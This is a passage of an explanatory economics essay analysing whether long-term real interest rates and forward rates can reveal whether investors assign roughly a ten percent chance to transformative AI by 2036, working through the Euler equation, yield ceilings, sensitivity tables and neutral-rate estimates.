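# Whether real interest rates can distinguish a ten percent chance of transformative AI

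## The argument from low real interest rates, and the terms it uses

Interest rates on long-term government bonds depend partly on what investors expect of the distant future. Since 2023 some economists have used these rates to infer how likely investors think transformative AI is, meaning AI that either raises world economic growth to about 30 percent a year or causes human extinction. People who expect to be far richer or dead in a few years have little or no reason to save. If investors took either prospect seriously, they would lend less, and borrowers would have to offer higher rates. Long-term rates, after inflation, were low when the argument first appeared, so its proponents concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI soon.

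The inference works best for strong beliefs. In theory, real interest rates can easily distinguish investors who see an even chance of transformative AI within five years from investors who see none. It is much less clear that rates can distinguish a five percent chance by 2036 from a ten or fifteen percent chance, because differences that small should affect rates only modestly, and many other things affect rates too.

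### Real rates, bond yields and forward rates

The interest rates that banks advertise are nominal, meaning they are not adjusted for inflation. Someone who lends $100 for a year at 4 percent gets back $104. If prices rise by 2.5 percent that year, the $104 buys what about $101.50 bought at the start, so the lender's purchasing power has grown by roughly 1.5 percent. The real interest rate is the nominal rate minus expected inflation. The AI argument uses the real rate because it concerns how much people will be able to consume later.

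Nobody can observe expected inflation directly, and it is hard to estimate, but inflation-linked bonds avoid the need to estimate it. The government that issues one raises its payments in line with consumer prices, so the buyer knows roughly what the payments will buy, and the bond's yield is close to a real interest rate. In the United States, these bonds are called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS). The yield on an inflation-linked bond is not exactly a real interest rate because it can include a liquidity premium, which is extra yield on a bond that is harder to trade, and a term premium, which is the extra yield investors require for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones.

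A bond's maturity is the time until its last payment. Its yield is the yearly return to someone who buys at today's price and holds the bond until then. If a bond makes a single payment of one unit after h years and costs P today, its yield y satisfies P = 1/(1 + y)^h. A rise in a yield from 2 to 3 percent is one percentage point, or 100 basis points.

A ten-year yield is an average over the whole decade, while forward rates separate the near years from the later ones. Suppose the five-year real yield is 1.5 percent and the ten-year real yield is 2 percent. A dollar grows to $1.077 in the five-year bond and to $1.219 in the ten-year bond. To match the ten-year bond, the proceeds of the five-year bond would have to grow by a factor of 1.132 (1.219 divided by 1.077) over years six to ten. That is 2.5 percent a year, which is the forward rate for those five years. It is a full percentage point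 above the rate for the first five years, although the two yields differ by only half a point.

Forward rates should reflect when investors expect transformative AI to arrive. If investors came to think it would probably arrive in 2034, forward rates for 2034 and after should rise. The ten-year yield should rise by less, since it is an average of forward rates over the ten years, and the two-year yield should hardly move. Short yields mostly follow the policy of the central bank, which considers the neutral rate, often written r-star, when setting that policy. The neutral rate is the real short-term rate consistent with stable inflation and full employment.

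### Why riches and extinction both raise rates

The usual starting point is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate over some horizon, and g is the growth rate of consumption over the same horizon. Impatience, ρ, is the rate at which people discount the future because it is later and because they may not live to see it. Curvature, σ, measures how fast marginal utility, the value to a person of one more unit of consumption, falls as the person gets richer. Economists also use the inverse of σ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. A curvature of 1 means logarithmic utility, so someone who becomes 30 percent richer values an extra dollar 1/1.3 as much as before, or about 77 percent.

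Suppose such a person is certain to be 30 percent richer next year. Lending a dollar means giving it up now, when it is worth a lot, and getting it back when it is worth less. To break even the lender needs $1.30 back, plus a little for impatience. The general form of this break-even condition is the Euler equation:

u′(C₀) = β(1 + r) E[u′(C₁)]

The left side is the marginal utility of consumption today. The right side is the expected marginal utility of consumption next year, multiplied by the interest earned and by a discount β for impatience. When growth is certain and modest, the equation is very close to the Ramsey rule. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, the economists who first set out the AI argument in full, give an example with 1 percent impatience and a curvature of 1. In their example, if growth rises from 2 percent to 30 percent with certainty, the real rate rises from 3 percent to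 31 percent.

Expecting a higher chance of extinction raises real interest rates because there may be nobody left to repay. Chow and colleagues give the example of a person who sees a 50 percent chance of human extinction next year and otherwise expects the same income as now. If this person borrows $10 and owes $20 in a year, they expect to repay only $10 on average, so they would keep borrowing at any real rate below 100 percent. By contrast, expecting a catastrophe that leaves survivors poor, such as a war or a depression, lowers rates because it gives people a reason to save beforehand.

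Expecting either riches or extinction raises real interest rates, so rates cannot separate the two. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) formalize this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* with a model in which asset holdings stop mattering to anyone after some unknown date. Bond prices in the model are the same whether that date brings extinction or unlimited abundance. This is convenient for someone who wants only the combined chance of the two, and it is one reason the argument uses bonds rather than shares. Extinction would make shares worthless, while explosive growth might raise their price through higher profits or lower it through higher interest rates. A share index could therefore stay flat while beliefs about AI changed a great deal.

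To check the model's logic against data, Chow and colleagues plotted yields on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada against economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years, and found that higher yields went with higher growth. They point out that the periods overlap and the four economies move together, so there are far fewer independent observations than dots on the chart. Andrews and Farboodi also list earlier studies, most of them using shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, that found a modest or even negative relationship. None of these countries has come near 30 percent growth, so applying the pattern to transformative AI takes it far outside the data.

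There is no such record for extinction, and the evidence concerns individuals. When a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives in Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on schooling. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings fit the idea that people have less reason to invest when they expect shorter lives, but neither shows how bond markets would respond to a risk to everyone at once.

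### Low rates as evidence about AI

Chow and colleagues published the argument on an effective altruism forum in January 2023. The 30-year US real rate had averaged 0.7 percent over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6 percent. In autumn 2021, the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of minus 2.4 percent. Real rates never rose above 5 percent in any of their data. When they put a 50 percent chance of transformative AI within five or ten years into the Euler equation, the predicted rates were far above any on record. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" such short timelines.

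On this argument, either investors are right and transformative AI is probably a long way off, or they are wrong and there is a great deal of money to be made. A rough estimate for the second case was that a rise of three percentage points in interest rates would cut the value of privately held US Treasury debt by about 12 percent, or some $2 trillion, with half of that, cautiously rounded down, coming from bonds of more than ten years. Anyone convinced of short timelines could bet against long bonds, or borrow cheaply now and spend the money on AI safety. A later version of the work, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), gives the two definitions used here: growth in world output above 30 percent a year for aligned AI, and human extinction for unaligned AI.

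The idea spread quickly. Anton Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) lists rising interest rates among the possible early signs of human-level AI. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) argues that rates would also rise in advance because households would compete to build up wealth if control of the AI systems depended on it. The economics blog Marginal Revolution objected, in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), that "economic growth" is not one thing. Maresca later built a model in which AI speeds up growth and lowers interest rates, and Marginal Revolution posted the abstract as *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

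Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) gave the boldest reading of the evidence a few months after the original post, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an essay contest run by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Most of the essay multiplies the chances of ten necessary steps, from new algorithms to cheap robots, and arrives at a 0.4 percent chance. In an appendix on investors, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that the one-year real rate in the United States was 1.2 percent on May 10, 2023, and call this "utterly at odds" with the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence) within twenty years.

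The one-year rate was an odd choice because, under the Euler equation, it depends on what people expect over the next twelve months. Even if investors were certain that transformative AI would arrive in 2040, a one-year loan made in 2023 would fall due long before it mattered. The paper also cites the 30-year rate, which stood at 1.6 percent and is much more relevant.

A few pages later, the same appendix treats the market evidence as only weak, because financial markets did badly at predicting the effects of computers, the internet and mobile phones. This is consistent with the earlier statement, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are very sure what investors believe about AI but less sure that investors are right. They do not address whether interest rates reveal what investors believe at all.

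Bond data can't do much to answer the other two questions until that middle one is answered. Chow and colleagues come close to it when they bring up Eugene Fama's point that nobody can test whether a market is efficient without also testing a model of how prices ought to behave. A low real rate might mean that investors doubt transformative AI, that the model linking beliefs to rates is wrong, or that something else is holding rates down. The Bayes factor measures how well an observation distinguishes between two hypotheses. It is how many times more probable the observation is under one than under the other. If a given ten-year real yield is about as probable when investors put the chance of transformative AI at five percent as when they put it at fifteen, the Bayes factor is close to 1 and the yield provides almost no evidence of which they believe, even if they are superb forecasters.

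### Where ten percent by 2036 comes from

The ten percent threshold goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more. He called that figure moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would arrive at 1 percent or more. The estimate rested largely on undocumented conversations, many of them with three young researchers, including Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. Karnofsky added that this view was important to Open Philanthropy's plan to give AI risk such a high priority.

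Five years later, Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, kept the date and put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He now had more evidence, including a survey of AI researchers that implied roughly 20 percent by 2036 and a projection of the cost of training a model as large as a human brain that implied more than 10 percent. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, reached 8 percent based on little more than how long people had been trying to build advanced AI and how much effort they had put in. Current forecasts differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting contests) gives 2047 as the year AI will outdo leading professionals in mainly non-physical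 work, assuming it does so this century. Andrews and Farboodi report that on Metaculus, a crowd-forecasting site, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 has been above 95 percent since autumn 2023.

Karnofsky's ten percent needs two adjustments before it can be compared with bond data. First, his definition is broader than the event that should move interest rates. He meant AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, which could happen without 30 percent growth or extinction, so someone who accepts his ten percent might reasonably give the narrower event a lower probability. Second, the forecast has to be adjusted for the time that has passed. Spread evenly over the twenty years from 2016, a ten percent chance implies about a 0.5 percent yearly arrival chance, which is the probability that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it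 has not arrived before. Spread over the ten years from December 2026, it implies slightly more than 1 percent. Someone who still says "ten percent by 2036" today therefore expects transformative AI at about twice the yearly rate that the same words implied in 2016.

Even so, a ten percent chance is a much weaker belief than those that low rates seemed to rule out. In the Mercatus Center's podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin called the argument a "simple gut check". He said that growth of 30 percent, or even 10, would certainly push rates up a lot, but that growth of 5 percent would be hard to detect from them. If an economy that otherwise grows at 2 percent has a ten percent chance of growing at 30, its expected growth is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30, or 4.8 percent, which is close to the case that Halperin thinks rates would not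 show clearly. Expected growth reaches that figure only at the end of the decade, once the full ten percent chance has accumulated.

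## How far a ten percent chance should move long-term real rates

Expected growth rises much less on average over the decade than it does at the end. Suppose transformative AI has a ten percent chance of arriving by the end of 2036 and is equally likely to arrive at any time before then. If it arrives, the decade includes five years of fast growth on average. Raising growth from 1.8 percent to 30 percent for those years adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 28.2, or about 1.4 percentage points, to average expected growth over the decade. With a curvature of 1, the Ramsey rule seems to imply that the ten-year real yield should also rise by 1.4 points.

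A ten percent chance of transformative AI should raise long-term real rates by about 0.7 percentage points. Even if the AI were certain to kill everyone on arrival, the rise would be only 1.05 points. Both figures come from applying the Euler equation to a bond whose buyer does not know whether or when transformative AI will arrive.

### From the Euler equation to a bond price

The Euler equation for a one-year loan extends easily to a bond that makes a single payment of one unit of consumption after h years. A buyer gives up P units today, each worth u′(C₀), and gets one unit back at maturity, worth u′(Cₕ). Setting the two equal, with a discount for impatience, gives the price:

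P = e^(−ρh) × E[u′(Cₕ)] / u′(C₀)

The only uncertain part is consumption at maturity, Cₕ. If transformative AI were impossible, consumption at maturity would be some known amount Nₕ, and the bond would cost:

P₀ = e^(−ρh) × u′(Nₕ) / u′(C₀)

Dividing the first price by the second removes impatience and present consumption:

P / P₀ = E[u′(Cₕ)] / u′(Nₕ)

So the possibility of transformative AI changes the price only through its effect on what a unit of consumption will be worth at maturity. With probability 1 − p the AI has not arrived by then, consumption is Nₕ, and the ratio is 1. With probability p it has arrived. Let m stand for the average marginal utility at maturity in those cases, as a share of what it would have been without AI. Then:

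P / P₀ = 1 − p(1 − m)

If AI has made people so rich that an extra unit is worth a third as much to them, m is one third. If nobody is alive, m is zero. The last step turns the price into a yield. With continuous compounding, a yield is −ln(P)/h, so the rise in the yield is:

rise = −ln(1 − p(1 − m)) / h

Yearly compounding makes the rises in ten-year yields a few hundredths of a point larger.

With 1 percent impatience, a curvature of 1, growth of 1.8 percent and no chance of transformative AI, the ten-year real yield is 2.8 percent, and a bond that pays $100 of today's purchasing power at the end of 2036 costs $75.58. A ten percent chance of extinction by then lowers the price by a tenth, to $68.02, and raises the yield to 3.85 percent.

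The starting yield of 2.8 percent does not affect the size of the rise. Anything that lowers the price ratio's numerator and denominator by the same proportion cancels out, so the calculation is more robust than a prediction of the level of rates. For example, many people cannot borrow against future income, and they save in case they lose it, which holds rates down. Chow and colleagues cite a benchmark case by the economist Iván Werning in which such frictions lower the interest rate but leave its response to growth unchanged. Frictions that AI itself eased or worsened would not cancel out.

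### The most that a given probability can do

Marginal utility cannot be negative, so m cannot fall below zero. That puts a limit on the rise:

rise ≤ −ln(1 − p) / h

For a ten-year bond, the limit is 0.51 points when p is five percent, 1.05 when it is ten and 1.63 when it is fifteen. If AI never leaves survivors poorer, m is also never above 1, and the rise lies somewhere between zero and this ceiling. (Outcomes that leave savers poorer can make yields fall.)

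Extinction reaches the ceiling, and so would abundance so complete that nobody had any use for a bond payment, because m would be zero in both cases. Finance theory normally excludes both. Andrews and Farboodi explain that it usually assumes a future payment always has some value today, because otherwise an investor could acquire for free a claim that sometimes pays out. They relax this assumption to allow futures in which payments are worth exactly zero. Instead of a utility function, they start from the more general result that in any market without free profits, a bond's price is the average of a discount factor across possible futures, whether or not people can insure against every risk. The ceiling still holds in that setting, provided that the discount factor in futures without transformative AI stays the same.

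A ten percent chance of transformative AI, spread over ten years, can raise the ten-year real yield by at most 1.05 percentage points, whatever form the AI takes. This ceiling matches the yearly chance of arrival, which is a little over 1 percent. Extinction risk reaches the ceiling because a 1 percent yearly chance of not being there to collect has the same effect on yields as an extra percentage point of impatience. The fact that ten-year real yields are far below 31 percent, the rate that goes with certain growth of 30 percent, is therefore not evidence for or against a ten percent chance.

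The calculation assumes that the possibility of AI changes neither present consumption nor consumption in a future without AI. Chow and colleagues make the same assumption when they set out the Euler equation, and say it is for simplicity. But people who expected riches might spend more now, leaving less for investment. If the AI then failed to arrive, they would be poorer than otherwise and would value their savings more. That possibility makes them more willing to save now, so yields rise less. In the extreme case where the economy can always turn saving into future consumption at one fixed rate of return, the interest rate stays at that return and only the amount of saving changes.

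Investment could also push rates up. Halperin said in the Mercatus Center interview that technology companies' borrowing to build data centers was probably raising rates already. If building for AI reduced present consumption enough, yields could rise above the ceiling. Maresca uses a model with capital, in which households change their saving before the AI arrives, and computes one-year and thirty-year rates for each year in which it has not yet arrived. The fixed-consumption calculation leaves out these responses, so its benchmark for the rise can be too high or too low.

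### When AI brings growth

With explosive growth, m depends on how long the growth has lasted when the bond matures. Suppose utility is logarithmic and the continuous growth rate jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year when AI arrives. If AI arrived at the end of 2035, people would be about 1.3 times as rich by the end of 2036 as they would have been without it, and an extra dollar would be worth 75 percent as much to them. If it arrived at the end of 2031, they would be about four times as rich and the dollar would be worth 24 percent as much. If it arrived tomorrow, they would be almost 17 times as rich and the dollar would be worth 6 percent as much.

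When every arrival date in the decade is equally likely, the average of these percentages is:

m = (1 − e^(−σΔh)) / (σΔh)

Here Δ is the jump in the growth rate, 0.282, and σ is the curvature. With σ = 1 and h = 10, m is 0.33. Arrival therefore reduces the value of the bond's payment by two thirds on average, so a ten percent chance of explosive growth has the same effect on the ten-year yield as a 6.7 percent chance of extinction.

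Putting this value of m into the formula gives the predicted rises. The middle column of the table uses Chow and colleagues' split, in which 15 percent of arrivals end in extinction and the rest in growth.

| Chance of arrival by the end of 2036 | Rise if AI always brings 30 percent growth | Rise if 15 percent of arrivals end in extinction | Rise if AI always brings extinction (the ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
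| 5 percent | 0.34 points | 0.36 points | 0.51 points |
| 10 percent | 0.69 points | 0.74 points | 1.05 points |
| 15 percent | 1.05 points | 1.14 points | 1.63 points |

If investors raised their probability of transformative AI from five to fifteen percent, the ten-year yield would rise by about 0.7 percentage points in the growth case and 1.1 in the extinction case. To distinguish the two beliefs using rate data, an analyst would have to detect a difference of that size despite everything else that moves rates.

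Whether the 30 percent growth rate is continuous or yearly makes a small difference. A continuous rate of 30 percent equals about 35 percent growth over a year. If 30 percent is the ordinary yearly rate, the rise in long-term real rates at a ten percent chance is 0.65 points instead of 0.69.

### Why the rise is only half the rise in expected growth

The Ramsey rule gave an estimate of 1.4 points because it raises the rate by the same amount for every extra point of expected growth. But a bond buyer who is already four times as rich as expected has little use for the payment. Becoming 17 times as rich can reduce the payment's value only from 24 percent to 6 percent of its value at the expected level of wealth. Expected growth includes all of that further gain, even though marginal utility can barely fall further.

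Meanwhile, the buyer has a ninety percent chance of ending up in a world without transformative AI, where the payment keeps its full value. In the original post, Chow and colleagues explain that the interest rate depends on expected growth, with each possible future weighted by the marginal utility in it. In the growth case, this weighting has the same effect on the market price as if investors valued a dollar equally in every future but put the chance of arrival at 3.6 percent instead of ten.

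The gap narrows as arrival becomes more certain, so the Ramsey rule is a poor guide when investors' beliefs are weak but a good one when they are strong. If investors were sure that AI would arrive during the decade but had no idea when, average expected growth would rise by 14.1 points and the ten-year yield by 11. If they knew it would arrive exactly halfway through, the yield would rise by the full 14.1.

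A standard correction for uncertainty does not help. Chow and colleagues give the version of the Euler equation for consumption growth that follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve:

r = ρ + σg − ½σ²Var

Greater uncertainty about growth, measured by its variance (Var), lowers the real rate because people save more to guard against bad outcomes. With the mean and variance implied by the ten percent chance, this formula predicts that the ten-year yield rises by only 0.18 points. With a curvature of 2, it predicts that the yield falls by about 2.1 points.

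These answers are wrong for a small chance of explosive growth because they assume a bell curve, which is symmetrical. A bell curve wide enough to include people becoming 17 times as rich also includes them becoming a seventeenth as rich, and the fear of that ruin pulls the rate down. In the growth case, consumption is either what it would have been or higher. The shape of the uncertainty can matter more than its size, so a model that assumes a bell curve could badly misjudge how such a chance affects rates.

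The same problem arises when someone infers growth from rates. Chow and colleagues fitted a line to their historical data on inflation-linked bonds and later growth. On that line, a ten-year real rate of 1.6 percent goes with average growth of 2.6 percent over the next decade, and a rate of minus 0.2 percent with growth of 0.7 percent. They called this taking the results "far too seriously". On the fitted line, each additional point of yield goes with just over one more point of growth. If investors' belief in a ten percent chance of explosive growth raised the ten-year yield by 0.69 points, an analyst using the line would infer about 0.7 points of extra growth, half of what the investors expected on average.

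### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The growth-case figures so far assume a curvature of 1, immediate growth of 30 percent and an even spread of arrival dates. The next table keeps the chance of arrival by 2036 at ten percent and changes one of these assumptions at a time.

| What changes | Rise in the ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 points |
| Curvature of 0.5 | 0.48 points |
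| Curvature of 2 | 0.86 points |
| Curvature of 5 | 0.98 points |
| Growth of 10 percent after arrival | 0.32 points |
| Fast growth starts three years after the AI arrives | 0.40 points |
| Any arrival happens at the end of 2028 | 0.94 points |
| Any arrival happens at the end of 2034 | 0.44 points |

Curvature is uncertain by a factor of about ten. Chow and colleagues say that economists usually set its inverse between 0.2 and 2, which means a curvature between 0.5 and 5. They also cite a study of mortgage borrowing in which Best and colleagues estimate the inverse at 0.1, which means a curvature of 10. That would bring the rise to 1.01 points, almost the ceiling.

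Their own estimates point to the low end. They compared changes in ten-year real rates with changes in professional forecasters' expectations of growth over the next ten years, using surveys covering up to 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, depending on the measure, and by 0.53 on average. That average would equal the curvature of savers' utility function if the function were of the standard kind and nothing else had moved both growth expectations and rates. With a curvature of 0.53, a ten percent chance of explosive growth raises the ten-year yield by about 0.49 points.

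This estimate deserves limited weight for two reasons. First, errors in measuring expected growth usually make such relationships look weaker than they are, so the true curvature may be higher. Second, to avoid outliers, Chow and colleagues excluded cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point from one survey to the next. The estimate therefore describes how rates respond to small revisions, while the AI argument depends on how savers would value money after growth had jumped by 28 points.

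Curvature matters less than the Ramsey rule implies. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 quadruples the Ramsey rule's prediction, from 0.7 to 2.8 points, but less than doubles the correct prediction. High curvature means that marginal utility falls quickly as people get richer, and once marginal utility is near zero, raising curvature further can hardly reduce it.

The growth rate after arrival matters more. Growth of 10 percent a year would be unprecedented for the world economy, but a ten percent chance of it moves the ten-year yield by only a third of a percentage point. This case falls outside the definition of transformative AI used here, but many people who talk about transformative AI would count it.

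A delay between the invention of transformative AI and the growth it causes has a similar effect. Chow and colleagues point out that their argument holds whether growth speeds up suddenly or gradually, so long as consumption is high by the time the bond matures. That condition is hard to meet on a ten-year bond. If companies need three years to build the factories and robots that turn a new AI system into 30 percent growth, systems that arrive in 2034 or later do not affect the ten-year yield, and the total rise drops to 0.40 points. Strictly, transformative AI arrives only when the growth begins, but a forecaster who gives it a ten percent chance by 2036 may well mean the invention.

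The date of arrival within the decade matters for the same reason. A ten percent chance of arrival at the end of 2028 moves the ten-year yield more than twice as far as the same chance at the end of 2034. The date of extinction within the decade does not affect the yield, since the payment is worthless either way.

Different beliefs can therefore produce almost the same yield. A five percent chance of extinction raises the ten-year yield by 0.51 points. A fifteen percent chance of 10 percent growth raises it by 0.49, and a ten percent chance of 30 percent growth raises it by 0.48 if curvature is 0.5. Even an analyst who knew that AI had added half a point to the yield could not tell which of these three beliefs investors held.

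### Longer bonds and forward rates

The effect on a thirty-year bond's yield depends mostly on what investors believe about the years after 2036. If they expect the risk to end then, a ten percent chance of arrival raises the yield by 0.35 points, because a loss of about a tenth of the bond's value is spread over thirty years instead of ten. The effect is almost the same whether the AI brings growth or extinction, because an extra dollar is worth almost nothing to investors after twenty or more years of 30 percent growth.

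It would be strange, though, to believe in a ten percent chance by 2036 and none afterwards. If the yearly chance of arrival stays the same, the total chance reaches 27 percent by the end of 2056, and the thirty-year yield rises by 0.93 points in the growth case and 1.05 in the extinction case. In 2021, Karnofsky forecast a ten percent chance by 2036 and about 50 percent by 2060. If the increase after 2036 is spread evenly, the thirty-year yield rises by 1.7 points for growth and 2.0 for extinction. That is five or six times the rise with no chance after 2036, even though the chance by 2036 is the same. The thirty-year yield is therefore a poor measure of beliefs about the next decade unless one already knows what investors expect after it.

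Forward rates show the effect at each date separately. The table gives the rise in the forward rate for a very short loan at each date, assuming a ten percent chance that transformative AI arrives during the decade, spread evenly over those years, and no chance that it arrives later.

| Date of the loan | Rise if AI brings 30 percent growth | Rise if AI brings extinction |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 0.25 points | 1.01 points |
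| End of 2029 | 0.58 points | 1.03 points |
| End of 2031 | 0.77 points | 1.05 points |
| Just before the end of 2036 | 1.01 points | 1.11 points |
| End of 2041 | 0.25 points | 0 |
| End of 2046 | 0.06 points | 0 |

In the growth case, near-term forward rates move little because even an AI that arrived tomorrow would not have had time to make people much richer. The effect grows over the decade, as AI becomes more likely to have arrived and to have had more time to raise incomes. The five-year yield therefore rises by 0.47 percentage points, and the forward rate for years six to ten rises by 0.91.

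The effect on forward rates fades after 2036, even though a transformed economy is still growing at 30 percent. The forward rate for 2046 compares the value of a payment at the start of a loan made that year with its value at the end. By then, worlds with transformative AI are so rich that payments there are worth almost nothing at either date. Nearly all of the value therefore comes from worlds where transformative AI never arrived, which have ordinary interest rates. If the yearly chance of arrival continues after 2036, forward rates stay about one percentage point higher.

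Interest rates could still be very high after transformative AI arrives. In the log-utility example, short-term real rates would jump to 31 percent, and in Maresca's model they settle at about 35 percent. Those future rates have little effect on today's bond prices because they would occur only in worlds where money was no longer worth much.

The table's two columns differ most at short maturities. Extinction risk raises forward rates by about a percentage point immediately, while the prospect of growth makes them rise with maturity. The shape of the forward curve can therefore help show whether investors fear extinction or expect growth, which the level of a yield cannot, but only to someone who already knows when investors expect AI to arrive. An extinction risk that starts near zero and grows over the decade would also make forward rates rise with maturity. Near-term rates also depend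 heavily on central banks.

### The same calculation in Chow and colleagues' model

The original post by Chow and colleagues contains a similar model with yearly steps, in a spreadsheet that readers can adjust. It assumes a curvature of 1, impatience of 1 percent, growth of 1.8 percent before transformative AI arrives and 30 percent after, and a 15 percent chance that the AI is unaligned and kills everyone. The chances of arrival come from Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when computers would become powerful enough to match the human brain. After smoothing, they are 2 percent a year until 2030, 3 percent through 2036 and 4 percent through 2052.

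With no chance of transformative AI, the model gives a real rate of 2.8 percent at every maturity. With Cotra's probabilities for transformative AI, it gives a thirty-year rate of 5.9 percent. The actual thirty-year rate at the time was 1.6 percent, so the model's rate was too high even without AI. Chow and colleagues call this a known problem with simple models of this kind and put more weight on the difference of about three percentage points between the model's two thirty-year rates. That is reasonable for estimating the size of the rise, but less helpful for deciding whether a rise has happened, because that requires knowing what the rate would have been otherwise.

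The ceiling formula reproduces their thirty-year rate of 6.3 percent when all transformative AI is unaligned. Cotra's yearly chances leave about a 36 percent probability that no transformative AI arrives in thirty years, which gives a ceiling of 3.4 points. Compounded yearly on top of 2.8 percent, that is 6.3 percent. When none of the AI is unaligned, their rate is only slightly lower, at 5.8 percent, because most arrivals leave many years of explosive growth before a thirty-year bond matures, and that growth lowers the bond's value nearly as much as extinction would.

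They also scaled the chances of arrival up and down. The right-hand column below adds the approximate probability of arrival by 2052, when the model's thirty-year bond matures.

| Chance of arrival in the model | Rise in the thirty-year real rate | Approximate chance by 2052 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent by 2043 | 0.5 points | 15 percent |
| 20 percent by 2043 | 1.1 points | 30 percent |
| 45 percent by 2043 | about 3 points | just over 60 percent |
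| 50 percent by 2032 | 6.5 points | 88 percent |
| 50 percent by 2027 | 13.0 points | 98 percent |

The continuous-time formula gives nearly the same figures for the two shortest timelines. Chow and colleagues said markets were rejecting those timelines, and rises of 6.5 or 13 points would be hard to miss. The top row is much closer to the ten percent chance considered here, since it implies only about a six percent chance by 2036. It adds half a point to the thirty-year rate, which is less than the 1.2-point gap between the model's rate without AI and the actual rate at the end of 2022.

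The spreadsheet also allows for a bad outcome short of extinction, in which the economy stops growing for good. With a 20 percent chance of such stagnation by 2053, which Chow and colleagues consider unrealistically high, Cotra's timeline raises the thirty-year rate by 2.1 points instead of three. The increase is smaller because people save more in case growth stops, which offsets part of the effect of AI.

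These scenario results date from January 2023. The main text of the November 2023 paper works through only the case where growth is certain to jump to 30 percent. Andrews and Farboodi cite a newer version from June 2026, retitled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They say it keeps the central argument and the qualification that greater uncertainty about consumption can push rates down.

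## What real rates would be without transformative AI

Assuming no transformative AI, Chow and colleagues' model gives a thirty-year real rate of 2.8 percent, but the actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent. This 1.2-percentage-point error is larger than the most that a ten percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 could add to the ten-year yield.

Whether a yield reflects any belief in transformative AI depends on what the rate would otherwise have been. If the model's no-AI level is right, an actual rate below it implies no such belief. But if forces missing from the model were holding rates down by two points, the rate without AI would have been 0.8 percent, and AI might explain the other 0.8 points of the actual rate.

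### The risk-free rate puzzle

Simple models of saving have long predicted safe interest rates higher than actual rates, and the economist Philippe Weil named this the risk-free rate puzzle in 1989. People in a growing economy expect to be richer later, so rates in these models have to be high enough to stop them all from borrowing.

The puzzle looks mild with a curvature of 1. But shares have earned several percentage points a year more than safe bonds. One way to explain this large reward for risk is to assume a much higher curvature, which means losses hurt more. In the standard utility function, curvature also determines how much people mind being poorer now than later. With a curvature of 5, 1 percent impatience and 1.8 percent growth, the Ramsey rule predicts a real rate of 10 percent.

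Changing the other inputs doesn't bring the predicted rate much closer to the observed one. Even with no impatience, a curvature of 1 gives a rate of 1.8 percent. At that curvature, the rate would fall to the 2022 average of 0.7 percent only if people preferred later consumption to present consumption. Uncertainty about the whole economy's growth also lowers the rate, but only slightly in normal times. If yearly consumption growth follows a bell curve and typically strays two points from its average, the Euler equation implies that this uncertainty lowers the rate by 0.02 points when curvature is 1 and by half a point when it is 5.

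The risks that individuals face are a better candidate. In the benchmark case that Chow and colleagues take from Iván Werning, the Ramsey rule gains an extra term:

r = ρ + σg − γ

Here γ reflects the income risk of whoever most wants to save. To match the rate at the end of 2022, γ would have to be 1.2 points. Chow and colleagues rely on the difference between their scenarios because γ, like any friction that AI leaves unchanged, cancels out of it.

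An analyst could subtract γ from actual yields too, if γ stayed the same from year to year. But the thirty-year US real rate was minus 0.4 percent at the start of 2022, so γ would have had to fall from 3.2 points to 1.2 within twelve months. Chow and colleagues thought that inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much likelier causes of the rise in real rates than a change in beliefs about AI. That seems right, but the model includes none of these causes, so it cannot show how much of the rise they account for.

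### How economists estimate the neutral rate

Economists can also estimate a normal level of real rates, called the neutral rate, from data. Central banks need this estimate to know whether their policy is speeding up the economy or slowing it down. The best-known method, from Thomas Laubach and John Williams, uses real GDP, inflation and the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the US central bank controls. The New York Fed publishes the results every quarter in *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest*.

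The method infers the neutral rate from its effects. A real rate above neutral should push output below the level the economy can sustain, and weak output should then push inflation down. If the real rate looks high but output and inflation don't fall, the neutral rate is probably higher than previously estimated, so the model raises its estimate. Part of the neutral rate depends on the economy's trend growth, and a catch-all term covers everything else. The Holston-Laubach-Williams model extends the method to Canada and the euro area, and its 2023 version allows for the unusual shocks of the pandemic.

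BNP Paribas cites the explanation that the estimated effects of interest rates on output, and of output on inflation, are "both relatively weak". A wide range of neutral rates can therefore fit the same historical data.

Another method requires no assumption about how interest rates affect output. *The Post‑Pandemic Global R* (2026), a post by Del Negro, Elbarmi and Pham on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, applies it to inflation and short- and long-term yields from 18 developed countries. Their model, a vector autoregression with trends, splits each series into a slow trend and temporary fluctuations. The global neutral rate is the trend in real rates that all the countries share, and the model also estimates a neutral rate for each country.

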